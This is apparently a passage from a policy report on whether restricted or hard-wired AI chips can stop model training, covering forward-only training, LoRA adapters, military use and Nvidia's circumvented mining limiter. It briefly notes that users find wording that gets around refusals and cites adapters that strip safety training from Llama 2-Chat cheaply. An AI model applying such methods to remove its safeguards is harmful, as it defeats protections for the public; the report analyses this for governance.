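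*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) compares such methods with training in BF16, a common 16-bit format, on models with 340 million to 7 billion weights. In one comparison, Nvidia's method had a final error about 0.9% higher than BF16's, and the researchers' own method reduced the gap to about 0.6%. Without random rounding, the gap was nearly 0.7%. The researchers report that NVFP4 performed about as well as BF16 when they further trained existing models and tested them on competition mathematics.

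There is less evidence that 4-bit training works for the largest models. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (2026) covers medium-scale models and says that its conclusions may not hold for larger production runs. But Nvidia first promoted NVFP4 for inference, so a chip limited to 4-bit matrix products would suit both inference and training. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart doubted that precision could reliably separate the two, since at least one company had trained a large model in an 8-bit format. Where 4 bits are too few, the chip's owner could combine several low-precision products into a more precise one, as scientists do to emulate double precision.

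### Training with forward passes alone

Even if a designer blocked backpropagation, the chip's owner could still train a model by changing its weights at random, running ordinary inference to test each change, and keeping the changes that help.

Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, presented an efficient version called MeZO. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. MeZO draws a random number for every weight, which gives a matrix of changes *Z*, and runs the model twice, once with a small multiple ε of *Z* added to the weights and once with the same multiple subtracted. If *L* is the error, the estimate of d*W* is

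$$\widehat{dW}=\frac{L(W+\varepsilon Z)-L(W-\varepsilon Z)}{2\varepsilon}\,Z$$

The fraction is a single number that measures how steeply the error rises in the direction *Z*. In the example above, suppose that ε is 0.1 and that *Z* has 1 and −1 in its first row and 1 and 1 in its second. The two runs give errors of 3.35 and 1.95, so the fraction is 1.4/0.2 = 7:

$$\widehat{dW}=\begin{pmatrix}7&-7\\7&7\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{compared with}\qquad dW=\begin{pmatrix}1&-6\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

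The estimate has the wrong sign for one weight and is far too large for others. Even so, subtracting 2% of it from the weights lowers the error from 2.5 to 1.81.

When a model has billions of weights, testing one random direction reveals little about each weight, so the program has to take many more steps, each tiny. Malladi and colleagues say that earlier theory predicted such methods would be catastrophically slow for large models. They found that MeZO matched backpropagation on several fine-tuning tasks while using as little as one-twelfth of the memory. They attribute this to pretraining and well-chosen prompts, which leave the model already close to being able to do the task.

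Others have found a larger shortfall. *Variance-reduced Zeroth-Order Methods for Fine-Tuning Language Models* reports a notable gap between MeZO and ordinary training when the task has no suitable prompt. In *AGZO* (2026), a model with a billion weights averaged 0.593 on six language tasks before training, 0.703 after MeZO and 0.738 after backpropagation. MeZO therefore achieved about three quarters of the gain from backpropagation, and the paper's improved method achieved 80%. MeZO also works on much larger models. In *Enhancing Zeroth-order Fine-tuning for Language Models with Low-rank Structures* (2024), it raised a 66-billion-weight model's accuracy at judging the tone of film reviews from 57.5% to 92.0%, although putting examples in the prompt gave 89.3%.

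Limited chip memory is also less of an obstacle to forward-only training. Katti, Sifaou and colleagues found in *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) that when memory is scarce, MeZO can achieve higher accuracy than backpropagation because a larger model fits on the device, though fine-tuning may take longer.

Evolution strategies extend the idea from one random change to many. The program tries *N* random changes *Eᵢ*, gives each altered model a score *f*, and moves the weights towards the changes that scored well:

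$$W\leftarrow W+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(W+\sigma E_i)\,E_i$$

Here σ sets the size of the random changes and α the size of the step. The obvious method is very slow for a large model, because each change is as big as the model. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows et al., 2025) introduces EGGROLL, which builds each change by multiplying two thin matrices. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, this takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. Most of the computation is then the same multiplication by *W* for every altered model, and EGGROLL reaches up to 91% of the speed of plain inference.

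EGGROLL would be difficult to exclude with an instruction set. It runs thousands of slightly altered models at once, as companies do when they serve customised versions of a model to different customers. Sarkar and colleagues calculate the sum in the formula as a matrix multiplication, which inference also requires. The chips need to exchange only scores, so 8,192 altered models produce about 32 kilobytes per update, compared with the 14 gigabytes mentioned above for backpropagation.

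Evolution strategies can compete with ordinary fine-tuning methods. Sarkar and colleagues compared EGGROLL with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which a model learns from scores given to its own answers. On an arithmetic puzzle, a 1.5-billion-weight model reached 35% accuracy with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO, using the same hardware for the same time. EGGROLL also did better with a 7-billion-weight model on school mathematics. It raised a 14-billion-weight model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 13% to 30% after 12 hours on 32 GPUs.

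Those results make the method look somewhat better than it is. The models were recurrent and used little memory for each answer, so EGGROLL could work on 1,024 answers at a time in the puzzle test, compared with 64 for GRPO. On transformers, Sarkar and colleagues found the two methods about equally good. The method is still improving, however. The version in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) needs one run of the model for each random change, where EGGROLL needs two. Given equal time, it did better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 settings, with models of up to 14 billion weights, and significantly worse in none.

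Pretraining is much harder for evolution strategies, because the model starts with no useful abilities. Sarkar and colleagues pretrained a very small model, with six layers of width 256, entirely in 8-bit whole numbers. In their largest experiment, they tried more than a million changes per step, which took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as backpropagation. The model scored 3.40 bits per byte of text, slightly better than the 3.58 of a transformer with the same depth and width (lower is better). But they trained the transformer with a simpler method than Adam, and both scores are far too poor for a useful language model. With two changes per step, as in MeZO, the result was clearly worse. Nobody has shown that evolution strategies can pretrain a large model, and the factor of 180 could well be higher against a stronger baseline.

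### Training that consists largely of inference

Reinforcement learning poses a different problem, because much of it is inference even when the developer uses backpropagation. The model generates many answers to each question, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use this method to teach models to reason through long problems.

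If the developer trains on every generated token once, generation accounts for 2 of the 8 operations per weight per token, or a quarter of the arithmetic, but it takes a much larger share of the time. A model generates an answer one token at a time, and *SortedRL* (2026) explains that the chips spend much of this stage waiting for weights and stored data to arrive from memory. They also wait for the slowest answers. In *BatchGen* (2026), the last few very long answers take 30–80% of the generation time and leave most GPUs idle.

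Measurements of generation's share of the time vary with the length of the answers, the model and the hardware. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports the highest, at over 95% when answers can be 32,000 tokens or longer. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports the lowest, from tests of a 32-billion-weight model on 16 Huawei accelerators.

If generation takes a share *g* of the time and a restricted chip makes only the remaining work *S* times slower, the whole job becomes *g* + (1 − *g*)*S* times slower. The last two columns of the table show the results of this formula for the measured shares.

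| Source | Setting | Share for generation | Overall slowdown if *S* = 10 | Overall slowdown if *S* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *History Rhymes* | Mathematics, up to 16,000 tokens | 91% | 1.8 | 9.9 |
| *History Rhymes* | Programming, up to 16,000 tokens | 84% | 2.4 | 17 |
| *SortedRL* | Up to 16,000 tokens | 70% | 3.7 | 31 |
| *BatchGen* | General estimate | 60–80% | 2.8–4.6 | 21–41 |
| *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* | Longer answers | 58% | 4.8 | 43 |
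| *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* | Ordinary answers | 49% | 5.6 | 51 |

An owner who also has some unrestricted chips can avoid most of this slowdown by using them for the weight updates. Developers already divide the work in a similar way. *RolloutPipe* (2026) says modern systems generate answers on one group of GPUs and update the weights on another.

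The two groups can contain different kinds of chip. *RollArt* (2025) compared Nvidia's H800, which is strong in arithmetic, with the H20, which has less arithmetic power but fast memory. On hardware of equal cost, the H20 took 49% to 79% as long as the H800 on jobs dominated by generating tokens, while the H800 was nearly twice as fast on jobs dominated by reading long inputs. The paper therefore recommends matching each stage to the chips that suit it best. An inference-only chip with fast memory could do the generation in such a system without breaking any rule about its instructions.

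The chips that generate the answers do need new weights after each round, so limiting how often they accept weights might hamper this arrangement. But companies also update the models they serve to customers, and the developer could use the same weights for several rounds with some loss of quality. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers may respond to limits on links between chips by moving more of the training computation into inference, where those limits have no effect. Ansari expects more generally that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for governance.

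### How large a slowdown would be enough

Supporters of inference-only chips can reply that the chips don't need to make training impossible. If training took a hundred times longer, few owners would attempt it. The slowdown needed to deter an owner depends on how many restricted chips they have, because they may be able to make up for slow training on each chip by using many.

Suppose that a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, takes a duration *T* to train on unrestricted chips. Suppose also that the cheater has *F* times as many restricted chips, each of which is *S* times slower at training, and that better algorithms have since cut the computing needed by a factor *A*. If the work divides evenly among the chips, the training takes

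$$T\times\frac{S}{F\times A}$$

For example, let *T* be three months and *F* be 10, which is plausible for a country that uses most of its chips to run models. With a slowdown factor of 2, the cheater's training run takes only 18 days. Scher and Thiergart similarly say that a state might accept training that takes twice as long. The factor would have to be 40 for the run to take a year.

This assumes that algorithms don't improve. If they improve threefold a year, the rate cited earlier, *A* reaches 243 after five years, and the factor must be about 10,000 for the same model to take a year to train. The lower figure is more relevant if the verifier only wants to keep the cheater behind rivals with unrestricted chips.

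None of the restrictions on backpropagation discussed above comes close to slowing training by a factor of 40 by itself. Recalculating intermediate values takes a third more computation, a transposed copy of the weights mostly takes up memory, and 4-bit training can be faster than training at higher precision. The Neural Engine ran at about a twenty-ninth of its maximum speed in Kumaresan's experiment, but better software would probably narrow the gap. Evolution strategies took 180 times as long to pretrain a tiny model, which would be enough for the lower target but far too little for the higher one. A verifier could rely on that slowdown only if the chip prevented backpropagation, and an instruction set that permits attention doesn't prevent it.

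Fine-tuning is much harder to prevent with a slowdown because it takes little computing. Sarkar and colleagues used 384 GPU-hours to improve a 14-billion-weight model at mathematics. Even if a restricted chip made this 100 times slower, an owner with 100 such chips could finish in 16 days.

A modest slowdown might still deter companies within a country. Scher and Thiergart think inference-only chips would be more useful for domestic regulation than for treaties, because companies have fewer resources than states, are more likely to obey the law, and employ people who may report violations. A company would also have to explain to its shareholders why it was training models on chips poorly suited to training.

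## Does building the model into the silicon give a firmer limit?

On every programmable chip described so far, the owner chooses the weights. A hard-wired model removes that choice, because the manufacturer fixes the weights in the chip's circuits. Hard-wiring limits which model the chip runs far more firmly than a restricted instruction set can, but it does little to limit what people use the model for.

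### Weights as data

To see why a list of instructions can't do the same job, take a tiny network with two bits as inputs, *x* and *y*, and two adjustable weights, *a* and *b*:

$$a\,\text{ReLU}(x+y)+b\,\text{ReLU}(x+y-1)$$

| *a* | *b* | What the network computes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | XOR (exactly one bit is 1) |
| 0 | 1 | AND (both bits are 1) |
| 1 | −1 | OR (at least one bit is 1) |

The chip does the same additions and multiplications in the same order in all three cases. An inspector who saw every instruction but not the two weights could not tell which function the chip was computing. Nor could an inspector tell apart two language models of the same shape by seeing their instructions without their weights.

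A rule could also fix the number and size of the layers, but many models share the popular shapes, and models with fewer layers also fit. Each part of a transformer layer adds its result to its input, so a layer whose output weights are all zero changes nothing. A chip built for exactly 32 layers can run a 20-layer model by setting those weights to zero in the other 12.

A programmable chip could authenticate weights and run only approved ones. An authority examines a model, computes a short fingerprint of its weights and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Before running a model, the chip recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature. Changing one weight changes the fingerprint, so an altered model fails the check. The authority can approve new models later, but anyone who defeats the check or steals the key can use the chip as an ordinary accelerator. The owner might also avoid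 the check, as with a limit on reloading, by passing weights off as input.

Hard-wiring needs no key and no check, because the chip has no circuits for loading another base model.

### Taalas's HC1

Taalas, a start-up founded in Toronto in 2023, has built a chip of this kind. *The path to ubiquitous AI*, by its chief executive, Bajic, presents the HC1, which contains Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights that Meta released in 2024. Taalas offers access to the chip through a public chatbot and an online service.

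The weights are in mask ROM, a kind of memory that nobody can rewrite. A factory prints the pattern of each layer of a chip with a stencil called a mask, and in mask ROM that pattern is the data. Bajic told The Next Platform (2026) that a single transistor stores four bits and does the multiplication that goes with them, but he did not explain how.

The chip's transistor count gives some support to this claim. Taalas lists 53 billion transistors on its product page, or about 6.6 for each of the model's 8 billion weights. SRAM, the usual working memory on a chip, needs six transistors per bit, so storing the weights in it at three bits each would take 144 billion. If the HC1 holds the whole model, it must use something much denser than SRAM.

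Keeping the weights next to the multipliers also explains why the chip could be so fast. To generate one token for one user, a conventional accelerator normally has to read every weight from memory. At four bits per weight, that is 4 gigabytes per token, so 17,000 tokens per second would require 68 terabytes per second, about three times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's Rubin.

The HC1 also has some SRAM, which holds any adapters the owner adds and the numbers that attention stores about earlier tokens. Software can set the context length, which is how much text the model can take into account at once.

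Nearly all the performance figures come from Taalas. *Hardwired*, an article published about three weeks after the launch, found no independent tests. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026) describes an outsider trying the chatbot, which displayed 15,000 to 16,000 tokens per second for typical questions. Taalas's own software produced those readings, but answers of about a thousand tokens appeared almost at once.

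| Claim | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Speed for one user | About 17,000 tokens per second | Taalas's own test |
| Speed compared with the fastest rival | Nearly 10 times as fast | Taalas's test of the HC1, and a mixture of its own and others' figures for rivals |
| Cost to build | One-twentieth | Taalas |
| Power | One-tenth | Taalas |
| Server | 2.5 kilowatts | Taalas |
| Time to put a new model on silicon | Two months | Taalas |

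To reach this speed, Taalas rounded the weights to a mixture of three and six bits, and Bajic acknowledges that the model performs somewhat worse than it does on a GPU. *Taalas HC1*, by a contractor who worked on the company's evaluations, says that the rounding clearly affects quality. Taalas says its next generation of chips will use a standard 4-bit format.

Taalas changes only two of its chip's more than 100 layers for each new model, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). The factory can therefore keep the rest of the design and replace the masks for those two layers.

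Building the model into the silicon moves the choice of model from the chip's owner to whoever controls the factory. An owner who can't make advanced chips is limited to the models that others agree to manufacture. A country with its own factory could order chips with a different model, and might wait only a couple of months for them if Taalas's figure is right.

Bigger models need more chips. The HC1 holds 8 billion weights, and Bajic expects a next-generation chip to hold up to 20 billion. At that density, a model with a trillion weights would need 50 chips. Taalas planned to put a frontier model on this hardware in the winter of 2026, which would be a much harder test than an 8-billion-weight model on a single chip.

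### The sale to AMD

AMD (2026), Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, announced on 6 August that it had agreed to buy Taalas, subject to regulatory approval. Kosmo's *Drei Ingenieure aus Ex-Jugoslawien* reports that AMD confirmed completion of the deal on 17 November 2026. It values the deal at about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on conditions that AMD has not published.

AMD plans to combine the technology with its Instinct GPUs in complete systems. This makes commercial sense, since a hard-wired chip could run a popular model quickly while the GPUs run everything else. But such a system would be of little use to a verifier. Its owner would have programmable accelerators in the same rack, so a limit on the hard-wired chips would not restrict what the system as a whole can run.

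### What the owner gives up

The owner of an HC1 cannot run a different base model on it. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* describes it as a chip that can execute only Llama 3.1 8B. The owner also cannot retrain the 8 billion fixed weights, by backpropagation or any other method. This is a strict limit in the sense used earlier, and better algorithms will not weaken it. Among the chips described so far, only the Bitcoin miner is more rigid.

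A verifier could also test the model before anyone manufactures the chip. If the model cannot help design a pathogen, for example, buying a thousand HC1s will not give the owner a model that can. On a programmable accelerator, the test result would no longer apply once the owner loaded other weights.

However, this permanence also makes mistakes hard to correct. *AI baked into silicon* points out that if a hard-wired model turns out to have a dangerous capability, the manufacturer cannot update it or revoke access. Even if approving the model later looked unwise, the chips could still run it until they wore out or somebody collected them.

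A developer could also use text generated by the HC1 to train another model on other hardware. At 17,000 tokens per second, one chip would generate about 1.5 billion tokens a day. Text from an 8-billion-weight model is mediocre training data, but text from a hard-wired frontier model would be much better. A ban on training with such chips would therefore have to cover their output, which is ordinary text.

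### Prompts and outside programs

The owner of a chip with fixed weights can still choose the input. For example, they can ask Llama 3.1 8B to translate a letter, summarise a report, write a program or compose a fraudulent email. Safety training may make the model refuse some requests, but the hardware doesn't enforce those refusals, and users often find wording that gets around them.

The host can also call the model repeatedly without changing any weights on the chip. Typically, a program on the host prompts the model for code, runs it, sends back any error message and requests a correction. The program can search the web or control other software in the same way.

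High speed makes this more useful. The HC1 could produce a thousand different answers of a thousand tokens each in about a minute. If the host can check answers automatically, for example by running code against a test, the owner needs only one of the thousand to be right. A verifier who judged the model by its first answer would underestimate what the chip and host can do together.

### How small an adapter is

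Bajic says the HC1 supports low-rank adapters, usually called LoRA. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input *x* by a fixed matrix *W*. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*:

$$y=xW+(xB)A$$

For a *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, *B* has 4,096 rows and only *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and 4,096 columns, where *r* is called the rank. With a rank of 16, *B* and *A* together have 131,072 weights, compared with 16.8 million in *W*.

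Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with seven large matrices. The table shows the number of weights in one layer and in a rank-16 adapter for it.

| Matrices in one layer | Size of each | Fixed weights | Adapter weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two in attention (queries and output) | 4,096 × 4,096 | 33.6 million | 262,144 |
| Two in attention (keys and values) | 4,096 × 1,024 | 8.4 million | 163,840 |
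| Three in the feed-forward block | 4,096 × 14,336 or the reverse | 176.2 million | 884,736 |
| Whole layer | | 218.1 million | 1,310,720 |

Across all 32 layers, the adapter has 41.9 million weights, or about 0.5% of the model's 8 billion. Stored as 16-bit numbers, they take up 84 megabytes.

A small adapter can greatly change how a model behaves. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, used adapters to remove most of the refusals from Meta's earlier chat models, with one GPU and for less than $200 per model. The owner of a hard-wired chip could train an adapter the same way on a rented GPU and then load it onto the chip. With forward-only training, the owner could even train the adapter on the chip itself.

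Even if the verifier had the manufacturer leave out the memory for adapters, an adapter could be stored in the memory the chip needs for context. With 16-bit numbers, Llama 3.1 8B stores 131,072 bytes for each token of context, so the adapter above takes as much space as 640 tokens, or roughly a page of text. The manufacturer would therefore have to leave out the circuits that add the adapter's result, and convince the verifier that no other circuits could do the same job.

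The permitted rank is just as important. If *r* were 4,096, the owner could choose *B* and *A* so that their product cancelled *W* and put another model's weights in its place, which would make the layer fully programmable. The HC1 cannot hold adapters that large for the whole model. Another 8-billion-weight model would take 3 gigabytes at three bits per weight, and the chip would have less than a gigabyte of SRAM even if every transistor not needed for the fixed weights were used for it. A future chip with more memory might hold them, so a rule that permits adapters should also set a maximum rank.

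### A frozen model as a computer

In theory, a language model with fixed weights can carry out any computation, given the right prompt. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) demonstrated this with an existing model in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*.

They used a Lag system, an old mathematical model of a computer that consists of a string of symbols and a list of rules. At each step, the system reads the first few symbols, finds the matching rule, deletes the first symbol and adds whatever the rule prescribes to the end. For example, if the string is ABBA and the rule for AB is "add C", the new string is BBAC.

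A Lag system resembles a language model, which reads a stretch of text and adds tokens to the end. Schuurmans and colleagues proved that a Lag system with 2,027 rules is universal. They then found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given a single prompt they had written, applied all the rules correctly.

Testing each rule once was enough to cover computations of any length, because the model should give the same answer whenever the same symbols come up. Its answer depends only on the prompt and the few symbols it reads, and the researchers had it always choose the most likely token.

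The result depends on assumptions that a real system only partly meets. The string can grow without limit, so something outside the model must store it and feed it back a little at a time. The model must never make a mistake, even after billions of steps. The demonstration also covers only one large model and one prompt. Llama 3.1 8B is much smaller, and with its weights rounded to three and six bits, it might not apply all the rules correctly.

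Qiu, Xu, Bao and Tong (2024) proved in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* that a single transformer of finite size can compute any computable function if the prompt describes how. The transformer runs the prompt as a program by writing out intermediate steps. A computation that takes *t* steps on a Turing machine needs at most a constant times *t* log *t* tokens.

This transformer's weights were designed for the proof, so the proof doesn't show that models trained on ordinary text can do the same. It also assumes that the context can grow as long as necessary and that the precision of the numbers can rise slowly with the length of the computation. Even so, a verifier has reason to care who chose the weights, because an owner who could order any model on a chip might order one designed to run programs. The chip could then run other programs even though its weights were fixed. The verifier would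 therefore need to examine the model as well as confirm that nobody can change it.

Running ordinary software this way would be extremely slow. In a Lag system, a symbol can be read only when it reaches the front of the string, so one step of the Turing machine may require the whole string to pass through the model. If the string has 1,000 symbols and every step needs one such pass, a chip that produces 17,000 tokens per second completes 17 steps per second. One core of an ordinary processor carries out billions of instructions per second, and each of them may correspond to many Turing-machine steps, so the chip would be well over 100 million times slower. The chip also needs a host, which can already run any program, so no owner would have a reason to run software this way.

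Universality is therefore a poor guide to what a frozen model adds, because the useful and dangerous tasks are the ones it learned during training and can do in a few thousand tokens.

### Cars and tanks

Many of those tasks are equally useful to civilians and soldiers. In a network that detects objects in pictures, most of the layers usually turn each part of the picture into a list of numbers that describe shapes and textures. A small final layer then combines these numbers into a score for each kind of object, such as "car" or "bicycle".

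If the list has 1,024 numbers, adding the category "tank" takes only 1,025 new weights, including one constant. Even if a manufacturer fixed every other weight in the circuits, an army could calculate the "tank" score on the host, as long as the chip outputs the list. If the chip outputs only the final scores, the army might use the "truck" score instead.

Commercial AI hardware is already used in weapons. Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported in June 2025 that Russia's V2U attack drone, which the agency said can find and select targets by itself, contains an Nvidia Jetson Orin. The Jetson Orin is a small programmable GPU computer that Nvidia sells for robots, cameras and other machines. A restricted instruction set would not have kept such a module out of the drone, because delivery robots need the same operations as the drone.

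Armies have adapted commercial language models too. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese armed forces had used an earlier Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence and question answering. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but days later Meta announced an exception to this ban for American defence agencies and their contractors.

The HC1 uses about 200 watts, according to *Hardwired*, and covers 815 square millimetres, so it would not suit a small drone. But small detection networks have fewer than 10 million weights. At the HC1's density, 8 million weights would take up less than one square millimetre, although the chip would also need memory and image-processing circuits. If Taalas's claims about power and cost hold for such networks, hard-wired detectors could be attractive for cheap weapons.

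Armies might still avoid frozen models because targets change. An enemy can add nets, cages and new camouflage to its vehicles within weeks, while making a new chip takes at least two months. An enemy that captured one chip could also test decoys against it until one worked, and that decoy would then fool every copy of the chip. An army with programmable chips could respond overnight by loading new weights.

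This is a real disadvantage for a detector with fixed categories and no adapters, but it matters much less if the target is part of the input. Some tracking networks take a small picture of an object and search each new video frame for that object, using the same weights whatever the object is. A drone operator can mark a vehicle on the screen, and the network follows it even if its training data included no vehicles of that type.

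Even fixed target categories may stay current for as long as a weapon needs them. Armies keep the same types of tank for decades, and an attack drone is used only once, so the next batch can carry a new version of the chip. Changes in what targets look like matter even less for language models, because an analyst who uses one to translate intercepted messages supplies new information in the prompt. A frozen model would make some weapons easier to fool, but a verifier could not count on this to keep hard-wired chips out of military use.

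## What happened when manufacturers limited chips to one use?

No treaty yet limits what AI chips can run, so the best evidence on how well such limits last comes from commercial products. Manufacturers have often sold chips intended for a single purpose, and some buyers have used them for others.

### Computing by drawing

Around 2000, most graphics hardware could only draw. A program supplied shapes, surface images called textures and some settings, and the hardware computed the colour of each pixel in a fixed series of steps. Film studios described surfaces such as marble or velvet with small programs that could branch and loop, which most graphics hardware could not run.

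In 2000, Peercy, Olano and colleagues got around this by drawing the same object many times (*Interactive Multi-Pass Programmable Shading*). They treated each drawing pass as one instruction that acts on every pixel at once. The image memory held the running result, and textures stored other values. The hardware could already add, subtract and multiply by blending a new image with the old one. To divide, the program looked up a reciprocal in a table and multiplied by it.

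If a choice differed from pixel to pixel, the program drew both options and used a mask to protect the pixels each option should leave alone. To loop, it repeated the passes until a test of the whole image found no pixel that needed another round. These methods are the same as those described earlier for chips without branches.

A Silicon Graphics workstation drew simple surfaces at about 5 to 13 frames per second. But the full language that film studios used needed two features that ordinary graphics hardware lacked. One was a wider range of numbers and more precision, since the hardware limited every value to between 0 and 1. The other was the ability to use a calculated number as a position in a texture, which amounts to the calculated address that Dolan's one-instruction computer depends on. Peercy and colleagues could demonstrate the full language only by simulating hardware with both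 features.

Larsen and McAllister (2001), in *Fast matrix multiplies using graphics hardware*, used similar equipment to multiply matrices. The program stretches one column of the left matrix and one row of the right matrix into two images and multiplies them pixel by pixel. This gives a rectangle that contains every product of a number in the column and a number in the row. The program draws one such rectangle for each column and adds up their brightness. For the two matrices from the training example, it draws two rectangles:

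$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\3&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5&2\\5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Ilie reports in *Optical Character Recognition on Graphics Hardware* that Larsen and McAllister's method matched the speed of a standard library on an ordinary processor, but with 8 bits of precision instead of 32. Larsen and McAllister acknowledged that the low precision limited the method's immediate use. Ilie nevertheless proposed using it to run neural networks that read printed characters, and to train them by backpropagation, although the hardware had no instructions for neural networks.

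Manufacturers soon began loosening the restrictions themselves. Thompson, Hahn and Oskin (2002) noted in *Using Modern Graphics Architectures for General-Purpose Computing* that graphics hardware was becoming more versatile, and they used it for matrix multiplication and a standard logic problem.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

By 2021, GPUs were fully programmable, but Nvidia wanted to restrict their use for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum because miners were buying gaming cards during a shortage. On 18 February, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that Nvidia's new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. The card went on sale a week later.

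The limiter depended on the chip and the card's firmware as well as the driver. Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* describes a secure handshake between the three. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060* mentions earlier claims that several levels of security would make the limiter unhackable.

Nvidia accidentally broke the mining limit about three weeks after the launch, when it released a developer driver without the complete limiter. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) explains that the card accepted the driver because it carried Nvidia's genuine digital signature. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people already had copies, which had no built-in expiry. Some other checks still worked, so the limit remained in some configurations.

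According to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*, Nvidia restored the limiter in a later driver, but this could not remove existing copies of the faulty driver. In May 2021, Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* announced that Nvidia was extending the limit to newly made cards of three models more powerful than the RTX 3060. The firmware on these cards rejected older drivers that lacked the limit, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*.

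NiceHash, which makes mining software, then recovered the lost speed in stages. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* covers the first two stages, and TechPowerUp (2022) covers the third, which involved a newer version of the limiter on two models. The table's last column converts each speed into a slowdown factor.

| Date | Cards | Share of full mining speed | Slowdown factor |
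|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | First RTX 3060 cards | About 50% | 2 |
| March 2021 | The same cards with the faulty driver | 100% in some configurations | 1 |
| May 2021 | Newly made cards with the revised limiter | About 50% | 2 |
| August 2021 | Cards with the revised limiter | 70% | 1.4 |
| Early May 2022 | Cards with the revised limiter | 100% | 1 |
| 19 May 2022 | Two models with the newer limiter | 90% | 1.1 |

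The revised limiter therefore lasted about three months at full strength and about nine more in a weaker form. *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* reports Tom's Hardware's test of the full recovery on an RTX 3080 Ti, whose mining speed rose from 77 million to about 109 million attempts per second. The lower speed is 71% of the higher one, so it probably reflects the earlier partial recovery, not the original limit. Before the full recovery, some miners also used the idle 30% of their cards to mine a second currency that the limiter was not designed to detect.

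The limiter may still have lasted long enough to be useful to Nvidia. By May 2022, Ethereum's developers planned to end mining within months. Tom's Hardware calculated that an RTX 3080 Ti earned about $3.50 a day and would take nearly a year to pay for itself. Miners therefore had little reason to buy more cards.

### A mining card that runs language models

Along with the limiter, Nvidia announced a line of mining cards that had no display outputs and so could not serve as gaming cards. The most powerful, the CMP 170HX, came out later in 2021 and sold for about $4,000 to $5,000. It has the same core design as the A100, a data-centre GPU widely used for AI, but Nvidia left fewer cores active and slowed some of its arithmetic instructions.

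Xing (2025), in *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*, tested whether such cards could still do AI work. Many were idle because Ethereum no longer used mining, and American export controls had made better GPUs hard to get in China. Xing connected one card to a small Linux computer and ran several standard speed tests, some with the programs as published and others with versions that did the same arithmetic without the slowed instructions.

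In 32-bit arithmetic, the card went from 0.39 trillion operations per second to about 6.2 trillion, an increase of nearly 16 times. That is still only half of what the circuits should manage, presumably because each replacement instruction does less work. Results for the other functions varied:

| Function | What Xing found |
|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic | Rose from about 3% of its theoretical speed to about half |
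| 64-bit arithmetic | Stayed at about 3% or less, with no known way to recover it |
| 16-bit arithmetic | Close to full speed in two tests, but about an eighth of that in PyTorch, a common AI framework |
| 32-bit whole numbers | Not significantly restricted |
| Memory speed | Close to the A100's |

Xing then ran a language model with 1.5 billion weights, stored in six number formats. Avoiding the slowed instructions helped the more heavily compressed versions but not those with 16-bit or 32-bit weights. The largest gain was in how fast the model processed a 512-token prompt. Xing reports a more than threefold gain in the abstract but "231% of original rate", or 2.3 times, in the results section. The two figures would agree if Xing meant an increase of 231%.

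Even after the recovery, the card processed prompts at only 14% to 45% of the speed Xing estimated by scaling an A100's results to the card's smaller number of cores. Xing suspects that the software could not use the card's matrix units. Text generation came closer to the estimate, reaching 50% to 78% of it for the compressed models. Generation depends mainly on memory speed, which Nvidia had left high because Ethereum mining also depends mainly on it.

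Two other limits stayed in place. The card has 8 gigabytes of memory, compared with 40 or 80 on an A100, which is why Xing chose such a small model. Its connection to the host is an old, narrow type that carries only about a gigabyte per second, so filling the memory takes about eight seconds. The narrow connection matters little to someone who loads a model once and then generates text, but it would badly slow a training run split across many cards.

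These results come from one author's tests of one card, and another card or other software might behave differently. Xing did not test training.

### Switched off or never built

When a manufacturer disables a function on a capable chip, the circuits for it remain. Once one person finds a way around the restriction, everyone else can download it. NiceHash's software restored full speed on most of the limited models at once, without any change to the hardware.

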